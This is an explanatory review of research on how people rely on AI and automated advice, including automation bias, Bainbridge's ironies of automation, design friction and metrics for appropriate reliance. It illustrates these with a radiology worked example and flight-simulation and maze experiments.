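# Cognitive engagement, reliance and automation bias in hybrid human-AI decision-making

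## What hybrid decision-making is and how reliance on machines came to be studied

In hybrid decision-making, an AI system advises and a person makes the final decision. Doctors consult diagnostic software this way, and pilots supervise automated flight-deck systems. Researchers study when people follow such advice and what would make them check it first.

In a typical case of hybrid decision-making, a radiologist reads a wrist X-ray on a screen that also shows the software's reading, which is that there is no fracture. She writes the report and is responsible for it. Her reliance is whether she follows or rejects the software's reading. Her trust is how she feels about the software, and it can differ from her reliance. At the end of a long shift, for example, she may follow software she does not much trust.

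If the software misses a break in the wrist and the radiologist accepts its reading, that is over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong. If the software correctly marks a hairline fracture and she dismisses it as a shadow, that is under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because one can tell the two apart. A radiologist who tossed a coin over each reading would sometimes be right, but her reliance would not be appropriate because she would not be judging the advice.

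Several tendencies push people away from that standard. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, in this case the image itself. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less because it has usually worked; after four hundred correct readings, the radiologist may only glance at images she would once have studied. Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer people see to influence their final answer, so a verdict already on the screen can shift her judgment even when she means to decide alone. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that this often happens after people have seen the system make a mistake, and they warn against treating over-reliance as the only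 kind of error.

Cognitive engagement is effortful thinking about the case itself, as opposed to passing the advice along. A hospital that wants its radiologists to keep looking at the image might add friction, a step that takes time or effort and is meant to make the person think. A cognitive forcing function is a form of friction that interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by requiring the radiologist to enter her own reading before the software displays one. That workflow is a human-first protocol, while an AI-first protocol shows the advice from the start. Some people will like the extra step more than others because they differ in need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

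### Omission and commission

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who studied pilots in highly automated cockpits, defined it in 1998 as the errors that result from using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divided these errors into two kinds. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, although other evidence called for action. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who does not correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan. An error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong prompt although other evidence contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the system's instruction. The radiologist makes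 an error of omission by overlooking a fracture that the software did not mark, and an error of commission by reporting a fracture because the software marked one in an intact bone.

Both definitions require that contrary evidence was within reach. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made a mistake, but not a biased one. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees it and defers to the machine anyway. The difference bears on remedies. Someone who never looked needs a reason to look, whereas someone who looked and deferred already has the evidence and is discounting it. (Studies that record a judgment both before and after the advice use a narrower count of automation bias: right first judgments that wrong advice overturned.)

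In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots in an engine-fire scenario to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when given wrong recommendations. Analysts have also used automation bias to explain why US Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three people, though an after-the-fact explanation is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

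### The flight-simulation experiment

People also miss events when they have no automated aid, so an omission error does not by itself show that the aid made anyone less watchful. *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, addressed this problem by giving the same events to people with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details the procedure of a study whose sample and error rates match those in the paper.

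Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had only the instruments. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

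| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On vigilance, the first row shows that students with the aid missed these events more than ten times as often as students without it. The second row has no comparison group because students without the aid received no directives. Its result is still striking, because students could have caught every wrong directive by glancing at a reliable gauge. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

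The aid was right about 94% of the time on each measure, but the students guessed about 82%, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain why they followed its directions. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. This finding comes from a questionnaire given to about forty people after the task, so it may partly reflect how the students explained their own behaviour to themselves.

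The last two rows show that the aid improved performance overall. Each student gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it announced correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. These figures imply that, if students had kept behaving the same way, an aid that failed on about one event in five would have given no net benefit, and an aid that failed more often would have left them worse off than having none.

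The participants were students pressing buttons rather than airline crews, and the aid gave only short prompts, whereas a present-day AI system can argue for its answer. Professional training did not reliably prevent over-reliance, however. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a related trial in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

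### Bainbridge's ironies

Skitka's students could settle any doubt by looking at a gauge. Most people who supervise machines have a harder job, for reasons that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where designers tended to regard the human operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. The operator was left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice meant watching the system and taking over when it failed.

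Bainbridge argued that both of those leftover tasks go badly. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the work requires more skill than normal. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Monitoring is also difficult. Vigilance research had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

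A further difficulty applies directly to AI advice. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system works properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

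Bainbridge's argument drew on other people's studies and concerned plants and aircraft that run continuously. A radiologist who still reads every image keeps up some of the practice that a control-room operator loses. But one of Bainbridge's asides closely anticipated the later debate. Research on memory suggested that people retain information better the more they process its meaning, and she wondered how much operators would learn from a display so good that they never had to think about it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, have since applied her notion of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, to human factors engineering itself and its reliance on training, procedures, design and still more automation. Friction is also a design remedy, so it too could enlarge the problem it is meant to solve.

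### Two kinds of thinking, and the value of ease

Writers on friction often explain uncritical acceptance with a dual-process account of thinking, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It holds that people reach most judgments through fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and only sometimes engage slow, analytical thinking (System 2), which can check the intuitive answer. Friction is supposed to prompt a switch from fast to slow thinking, so that someone compares a verdict with the X-ray instead of accepting it on sight. Critics object that speed, effort and awareness do not divide neatly into two systems, and an expert's instant recognition of a fracture may be better than a novice's long deliberation. Difficulty also doesn't reliably produce deeper thought. In 2020, Taylor and colleagues tested Sans Forgetica, a typeface deliberately made hard to read so that readers would process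 the text more deeply. Readers found it harder to read but remembered no more. The two systems are a convenient shorthand, but only studying people's decisions can show whether a given kind of friction works.

Interface designers, meanwhile, had spent decades reducing the effort their systems required. *Per Aspera ad Astra, or Flourishing via Friction* (Natali, 2023) traces this attitude to the maxim "Don't Make Me Think!", the title of a popular book on web usability. Standard questionnaires reflect the same preference. Under the Technology Acceptance Model of 1989, a system does better if it takes little mental effort to use, and NASA's Task Load Index counts mental demand as part of a user's burden. This is sensible for a ticket machine, because the traveller already knows where she is going and gains nothing by thinking about the buttons. But a hospital employs a radiologist to think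 about the diagnosis. An interface that makes agreeing with diagnostic advice the easiest action may score very well on such questionnaires while she stops thinking for herself.

### The turn towards friction

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2019), in *Programmed Inefficiencies in DSS-Supported Human Decision Making*, proposed building some of the effort back into the use of decision support systems (DSS). They defined programmed inefficiencies as features meant to make a doctor's reliance on the system less obvious or more difficult. Their example was DataWise, a medical system that asked doctors for several inputs and displayed qualitative pictures instead of a precise and possibly misleading number. Doctors in two clinical settings were still testing prototypes at the time, so the paper did not yet show how these features affected decisions.

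Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, and the philosopher Evan Selinger had reached a similar position for different reasons. In their 2018 book *Re-Engineering Humanity* they wrote that "some friction, some inefficiency, even some transaction costs may be necessary" for human flourishing. *Stimulating Cognitive Engagement in Hybrid Decision-Making* (Natali, Frischmann and Cabitza, 2024) summarises the argument that economic and political pressures drive designers towards speed and scale, and that the resulting systems erode people's autonomy and deprive them of occasions to exercise their abilities. Cabitza was concerned with biased diagnosis and the loss of skill, which researchers can measure. Frischmann and Selinger's argument would hold even if friction had no effect on error rates, because it concerns what people become when machines spare them every effort. Advocates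 of friction draw on both arguments, but each needs its own evidence.

The two lines of research were brought together at a half-day workshop in Malmö on 11 June 2024. Chiara Natali, then a doctoral student in Cabitza's department at the University of Milano-Bicocca, organised it with Cabitza and Frischmann. The workshop gave the programme its name, "Frictional AI", and included eight papers, on subjects from decision support with opposing explanations to a robot that delays its moves in a turn-taking game. The organisers were responding partly to conversational systems, which they expected to increase reliance because they are fluent and easy to use.

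The workshop's central claim is that over-reliance comes from design as well as human weakness. In their February 2024 proposal, Natali and colleagues challenged the view that over-reliance "stems solely from inherent and unavoidable cognitive biases" and placed much of the responsibility on designers and programmers. By writing "solely", they conceded that such biases play some part, whereas in September 2023 Natali had proposed focusing on how people design and deploy technology "instead of" attributing over-reliance to human limitations.

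The milder version has good support. In the 1999 experiment, adding the aid raised the rate of missed events from 3% to 41%, even though the events were identical. Changing the checklist in the engine-fire study tripled the rate of wrong shutdowns. CSET's *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise looks for causes in technical design and organisations as well as the user. Individual differences remain, though, as some of Skitka's students followed every wrong directive while others with the same aid followed few.

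The further claim that designers should respond by adding effort needs its own evidence. Going by the 1999 figures, friction strong enough to make those students ignore the aid altogether would have prevented about six errors per student but caused about eleven.

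## How over-reliance and automation bias are measured

Counting only the wrong advice that people accepted would have made that friction look like a success, because the count would have left out the errors the friction caused. To measure reliance properly, researchers have to record how people respond to both good and bad advice, and preferably what they thought before they saw it. Researchers combine these records in several ways, and the choice of method can determine whether a study reports an improvement.

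### Trust ratings and behaviour

People's feelings about a system are the easiest thing to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions, and 20 of them also collected ratings such as trust, confidence and usefulness. These ratings help designers learn how people experience a system, but they do not show whether people relied on it appropriately. Someone may trust a system highly just because its output tends to match her own judgment.

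Trust is also only one reason people follow advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions others, including saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do.

In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement, which includes following bad advice. Participants who drew on the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, while those who drew on its explanations reported relying on it more.

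### Eight patterns of judgment, advice and decision

Behavioural measures record whether each of three judgements about a case is right or wrong. For example, the radiologist enters her own reading of the wrist, sees the software's reading, and then signs off a final one. This gives eight possible sequences. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, call these sequences reliance patterns and connect them with cognitive biases. The labels below come from the workshop proposal by Natali and colleagues. In the codes, 1 stands for right and 0 for wrong.

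| Code | First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Bias or effect inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | automation complacency |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | extreme algorithmic aversion |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | detrimental algorithmic aversion |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | algorithm appreciation |
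| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | automation bias |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | beneficial algorithmic aversion |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | extreme algorithmic aversion |
| 111 | right | right | right | beneficial reliance | confirmation bias (in later cases) |

Some of the names are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" describes a radiologist who was wrong and then accepted correct advice, but over-reliance usually means accepting incorrect advice.

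The last column is a bigger problem because, unlike the others, it gives a reason for what happened, and three recorded answers seldom establish a reason. Complacency, for example, means reduced monitoring, but a radiologist who misses a faint fracture that the software also misses (000) may have studied the image as carefully as anyone could. The software's agreement may have stopped her from looking again, or she may have looked again and still seen nothing. The label for 111 is a prediction about later cases, so nobody can check it against this one. In a yes-or-no task, 001 and 110 mean that someone changed an answer that the software had agreed with. Extreme aversion might explain that, but so might a second look at the image or a misclick.

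Researchers do not always agree on the reason either. The workshop proposal attributes 010 to an aversion to algorithms. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same research group, refers to self-anchoring, the pull of the person's own first answer. The person may also have had a sound reason for her reading that happened to fail in this case.

Even the pattern 100 (a correct first answer, wrong AI advice and a wrong final answer), which two-step studies count as automation bias, is ambiguous. An experimenter cannot tell from the three answers whether the radiologist had contrary evidence available or whether she looked at it. The pattern therefore cannot be used to distinguish weak automation bias from strong, or either of them from a reasonable decision to trust a system that is usually right.

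### Three views of the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis sort the experiments by how they use these patterns. Ten experiments take what the review calls the traditional view, which leaves out the person's first judgment. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance, and everything else counts as appropriate reliance. On this view, a radiologist over-relies in both 000 and 100, although in 000 the software did not change her answer.

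Another ten take the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). It asks whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who agreed with the advice from the start gives no sign of having relied on it, so this view uses only the four patterns in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. It yields two measures. Writing n(011) for the number of cases with the pattern 011, and so on:

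- Relative AI reliance: RAIR = n(011) ÷ [n(011) + n(010)]
- Relative self-reliance: RSR = n(101) ÷ [n(101) + n(100)]

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first judgments that people fixed after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first judgments that they kept after receiving wrong advice. Both equal 1 for someone who always chooses correctly between their own judgment and the advice.

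*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports these measures alongside two simpler ones that don't depend on whether the AI was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

The dominance view, which two experiments take, uses all eight patterns and asks how far the technology sways people, for better or worse. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a negative component, automation bias, from a positive one, algorithm appreciation. Campagner and colleagues give the odds ratios for the two harmful patterns, where N is the number of decisions:

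- Automation bias = [n(100) ÷ (N − n(100))] × [(N − n(101)) ÷ n(101)]
- Self-anchoring = [n(010) ÷ (N − n(010))] × [(N − n(011)) ÷ n(011)]

The first compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. A value of 1 means that the two outcomes are equally common, and a larger value means that wrong advice wins more often than it loses. The second does the same for wrong first judgments and right advice. A third ratio compares error rates without and with the AI:

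- Effect on errors = [unaided error rate ÷ (1 − unaided error rate)] × [(1 − aided error rate) ÷ aided error rate]

Here a value above 1 means that people made fewer errors with the AI.

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between people and AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely. The self-anchoring value for MRI readings was 6.94, which would mean that clinicians kept wrong first judgments much more often than they corrected them after right advice, a pattern that a high agreement rate would not have revealed.

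For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

- Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a doctor puts a child's bone age at 10 years, sees an AI estimate of 14 and settles on 13, the weight of advice is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. It is the same whether the child's bone age is actually 14 or 10. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula would divide by zero.

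### A worked example

In an invented example, a radiologist and a software tool each check 100 wrist X-rays for fractures. Both are right in 58 cases, only the radiologist in 12, only the software in 22, and neither in 8. The radiologist alone would score 70%, and the software alone would score 80%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 92%.

Now suppose she sees the advice and keeps her answer whenever the software agrees with it. Of the 12 cases in which only she was right, she keeps her answer in 5 and gives it up in 7, so her RSR is 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42. Of the 22 cases in which only the software was right, she switches in 16, so her RAIR is 16 ÷ 22, or 0.73. Her final score is 58 + 5 + 16, or 79%, which is nine points higher than without the advice but one point lower than if she had copied the software every time.

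Her rate of over-reliance depends on the definition used. The traditional view counts how often she ended up with the same wrong answer as the advice, which was 15 of the 20 times the advice was wrong, or 75%. The appropriateness view counts only the 12 cases in which she was right before receiving wrong advice. She switched to the wrong answer in 7 of them, or 58%. An appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis divides those 7 by all 34 initial disagreements, which gives 21%. Rates of "over-reliance" in different papers may therefore have different denominators and measure different things.

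Suppose the hospital then adds friction, and she becomes more reluctant to change her answers. She now keeps 8 of her 12 right answers instead of 5, but accepts the software's correction in 13 of the 22 cases instead of 16.

| Measure | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) |
| RSR | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| RAIR | 0.73 | 0.59 |
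| Agreement fraction | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Switch fraction | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio for automation bias | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| Odds ratio for self-anchoring | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Odds ratio for the effect on errors | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Over-reliance falls on every measure, but accuracy does not change, because she avoids three harmful switches and misses three helpful ones. In a paper that reported only over-reliance, this would look like a benefit. This is a real risk, since 13 of the experiments in the review report over-reliance and only 8 report under-reliance as such, although others use RAIR.

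Equal accuracy does not always mean equal results for patients. A missed fracture and an unnecessary plaster cast harm patients differently, and friction might reduce one error while increasing the other. To detect this, the experimenter would have to count missed fractures and unnecessary casts separately, because accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice can each lead to either error.

Real data show the same trade-off in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. People accepted more correct AI advice after an initial mistake, but also abandoned more of their own correct judgments. The intervals are so wide that either effect could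 be large or trivial.

A score that combines accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice can hide which of the two changed. If advice is mostly right, anything that makes people more compliant will tend to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a measure of "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

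### Judging reliance without hindsight

All the measures so far depend on how a decision turned out, which the radiologist did not know when she made it. The software was right in 22 (65%) of her 34 disagreements with it. If she could not tell those cases from the others, it would be sensible for her to follow the software every time, but an experimenter would then count the 12 cases it got wrong as over-reliance.

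Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition leads to contradictions for this reason. When a person working with an AI beats the person alone but not the AI alone, it seems that the person should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers often find that most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong advice. The radiologist who scored 79%, for example, would have gained a point by always following the software, although she accepted wrong corrections (7) more often than she refused right ones (6).

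Their alternative separates how often people follow the AI from how well they judge when to follow it. The reliance level is the probability that a person adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. The appropriate level is that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. A person over-relies if her reliance level is above the appropriate level and under-relies if it is below, regardless of the outcome of any single case.

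Guo and colleagues then compare four scores, which the example can supply if the X-rays contain enough information to settle every disagreement:

- The baseline is the better of always using one's own answer and always using the AI's, here 80%.
- The benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker, here 92%. The 12 points between baseline and benchmark are the most that combining the two could add.
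- The third score belongs to a rational decision-maker who must switch exactly as often as the real person does, but may pick the cases. The radiologist switched 23 times. The best anyone could do with 23 switches is to take all 22 good ones and a single bad one, which gives 91%.
- The last is the score she actually achieved, 79%.

The gap between 92% and 91% is her reliance loss, which came from switching once too often. The gap between 91% and 79% is her discrimination loss, which came from switching in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 12-point gap to compare studies.) Poor discrimination accounts for 12 of the 13 points she lost, so telling her to trust the software a little less would have made almost no difference.

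This account separates two effects of the friction in the example. She now switches 17 times, when a rational decision-maker would switch 22 times. Someone who chose those 17 cases perfectly would score 87%, so she loses 5 points by switching too seldom and 8 by choosing the wrong cases. Friction has made her better at telling good advice from bad but too reluctant to take it, and the two effects cancel out. This is more hopeful than "no effect on accuracy", because switching too seldom and choosing the wrong cases may have different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that people with mistaken beliefs about an AI's accuracy may need figures on how often it is right. People who fail to use the information in front of them may need incentives, a better display or a cognitive forcing function.

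The framework also weights errors by how much they reduce the chance of a correct decision. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right in a given case, choosing the one less likely to be right is a small mistake. If the AI is far more likely than the person to be wrong, following it is a serious mistake. The conventional measure counts each as one instance of over-reliance.

Whether the radiologist relies too much or too little on the software depends on how much the X-rays can reveal. Suppose that nothing on them could have shown who was right in those 34 cases. The best policy would then be to follow the software every time, and the highest achievable accuracy would be 80%. With the same 23 switches, the radiologist would be under-relying badly. An experimenter has to estimate what a rational person could have learned from the image, and an expert may see clues in it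 that the experimenter's data do not include. The framework also restricts the decision-maker to two answers, her own or the AI's. This suits a yes-or-no question better than a diagnosis, where disagreement might lead a doctor to a third possibility.

### When there is no first judgment

RAIR, RSR and the framework of Guo and colleagues all require knowing what the person would have answered without the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review therefore used a two-step procedure in which people answered, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of these were part of a larger set of experiments.

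An experimenter who doesn't record people's answers before they see the advice can still count how often they end up agreeing with wrong advice, but can't tell whether the advice influenced them or they agreed by coincidence. The radiologist's final decision matched the software's in 89 of the 100 cases, but in 66 of those she had already reached the same answer. Under the traditional view, all 15 of the wrong recommendations she accepted count as over-reliance, although 8 of them matched a mistake she had already made.

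A control group that works without the AI, like the one in the flight-simulation experiment, is a partial substitute. It shows the AI's average effect, but not which people changed their minds or in which cases. A group that made seven bad switches and sixteen good ones would gain nine points, the same as a group that made nine good switches and no bad ones.

Asking people to record a judgment before they see the advice is itself a human-first protocol, which may reduce reliance. Most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance thus comes from a workflow that many users of AI never follow. When software displays its verdict beside the image, there is no first judgment to record, and two-step experiments may underestimate how often its users over-rely on it. As a compromise, Guo and colleagues use an illustrative design in which participants judge all the cases alone first and return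 to them later with the AI. The gap makes it less obvious to participants that they are revising an answer, although they may remember some of the cases.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A hospital may care less about reliance patterns than about whether the radiologist and the software do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In the worked example, the pair scores much higher than the radiologist alone but one point lower than the software alone, so it does not achieve complementary performance.

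That result is typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), pooled experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, though it generally did better than people alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. Combining people and AI tended to help when the person was the stronger of the two and to hurt when the AI was. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, also conclude from meta-analytic evidence that gains depend heavily on the task and on how people and AI interact. They propose an index equal to the joint score minus the better solo score, divided by the better solo score. For the radiologist it is (79 − 80) ÷ 80, or about −0.01.

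The pooled experiments used older AI systems. Better systems could help people more, but the human-AI pair would then have to outperform a stronger AI. An average across experiments also does not explain why a pair failed in any one of them. People may have followed the AI too rarely or in the wrong cases, or there may have been little to gain because they and the AI made the same mistakes. For example, if both miss the same faint fractures, people will still miss them even if they follow the AI only when it is right.

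### Who took part

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. The average experiment had about 309 participants. About 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used simulated AI rather than a working system.

Using novices also makes RSR harder to measure, because it depends on cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, and novices at a hard task produce few of them. The worked example has 12 such cases in every 100, so a participant who judges 20 cases would meet two or three, too few for her individual RSR to mean much. Novices may also have good reason to defer, since they know less than the system does, and a paid worker has little to lose by accepting a wrong answer. A radiologist knows more than a novice and is more accountable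 for mistakes.

Professionals do not necessarily rely on AI more appropriately than crowd workers. Training did not protect the pilots who received the false engine-fire message or the radiologists who read mammograms. Clinicians in the four studies by Campagner and colleagues also differed by field, with strong self-anchoring in MRI readings and the greatest AI influence in X-ray readings. A figure from crowd workers is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem in a hospital, and perhaps even to whether clinicians rely on AI too much or too little.

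### Advice that comes as conversation

Every measure above assumes an identifiable piece of advice and a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that large language models, which power today's chatbots, often provide neither. A person writing a report with a chatbot may ask a question, use one paragraph of the reply, reject another, and then ask a second question based on a plan the first reply suggested. She never accepts or rejects the advice as a whole, and her second question may no longer show what she would have thought alone. A single reply can also contain both a correct fact and a faulty inference. Questions about careers or moral problems may have no single correct answer to score her against.

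Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. For written work, researchers could measure how much of the system's text survives in the final version, sentence by sentence, and track how that share changes over a conversation. This would measure the system's influence but not the quality of the borrowed sentences. For open-ended tasks, they suggest judging reliance by results, so that someone over-relies if they use the system and don't achieve what they wanted. This definition has a worse form of the weakness that Guo and colleagues found in the older one, because a person can take excellent career advice and still not get the job.

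Two of their other suggestions suit tasks with checkable facts. Experimenters can plant errors in a system's output and compare how often people rely on the correct and the incorrect parts. They can also record whether people verify what they read, for instance by opening the sources a chatbot cites. Unlike the eight patterns, a record of checking can partly explain why an error got through, because it distinguishes people who never checked from those who checked and were still persuaded.

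## Why people skip checking: the effort and the value of a check

A log of the sources a person opened can show that she accepted an answer unchecked, but not why. Researchers offer two explanations. One is an automatic bias, in which people anchor on the verdict or assume that the machine's judgment is better than their own, without really considering whether to check. Raees and Papangelis list belief in a system's superiority, brought on by complacency or automation bias, among the causes of over-reliance. The other explanation is that people choose not to check because the advice is usually right and they judge that checking isn't worth the effort.

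The two explanations suggest different remedies. If over-reliance is automatic, designers have to interrupt it. If it is a choice, people should check more when checking becomes easier or being right becomes more valuable. A warning that the software can err would have little effect on a radiologist who already knows this and has decided to take the risk.

### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to rely on an AI's advice. They can accept the advice, ignore it and do the task alone, or verify it with whatever help the system provides. Each option takes some time and mental effort and has a benefit, such as pay or the satisfaction of being right. People weigh the effort against the benefit and take the option that seems best. Accepting the advice takes almost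 no time or effort, but it lets the AI's mistakes through.

On this account, over-reliance should rise as a task gets harder, because checking takes more effort while accepting the AI's answer still takes none. It should fall as the reward for a right answer grows. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easier, and many do not. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient of a meal takes about as much effort as estimating the total unaided.

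"Choice" is a slightly misleading word here, since Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort and value of a check subconsciously. The radiologist may not remember deciding anything, which makes the choice look much like a bias. Unlike a bias, though, a choice should change when the effort or reward changes, and experimenters can vary both.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues did so in five studies with 731 online workers. Each maze had one starting point and four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a path to it drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

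Study 1 compared these two groups, 340 people in total, on easy (10 × 10), medium (25 × 25) and hard (50 × 50) mazes. In Study 2, 170 new participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right") and were compared with the 170 from Study 1 who had seen it drawn. In Study 4, 114 new participants solved hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

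The table shows how much over-reliance fell in each comparison. The figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. Where the interval includes zero, the study found no clear effect.

| Change | People compared | Fall in over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze instead of medium, no path shown | 85 | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Path drawn, easy maze | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
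| Path drawn, medium maze | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Path drawn, hard maze | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Path drawn instead of written, medium maze | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Path drawn instead of written, hard maze | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Path drawn, hard maze, with bonuses | 114 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

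Most of these results fit the account. People over-relied more when mazes were harder, and the drawn path clearly helped only on the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. Written directions were no better than no path at all. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the drawn path to help on the medium mazes too, but that prediction failed.

Study 3 was exploratory and made the AI's mistakes more obvious. For 16 new participants, the drawn path stopped at the wall it would have wrongly crossed. For another 15, it turned blue from the wall onward. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong suggestion. A sample of 15 people who each saw about three wrong suggestions is too small to show that the rate is exactly zero, but the result is evidence against a bias so strong that people follow advice they can see is wrong.

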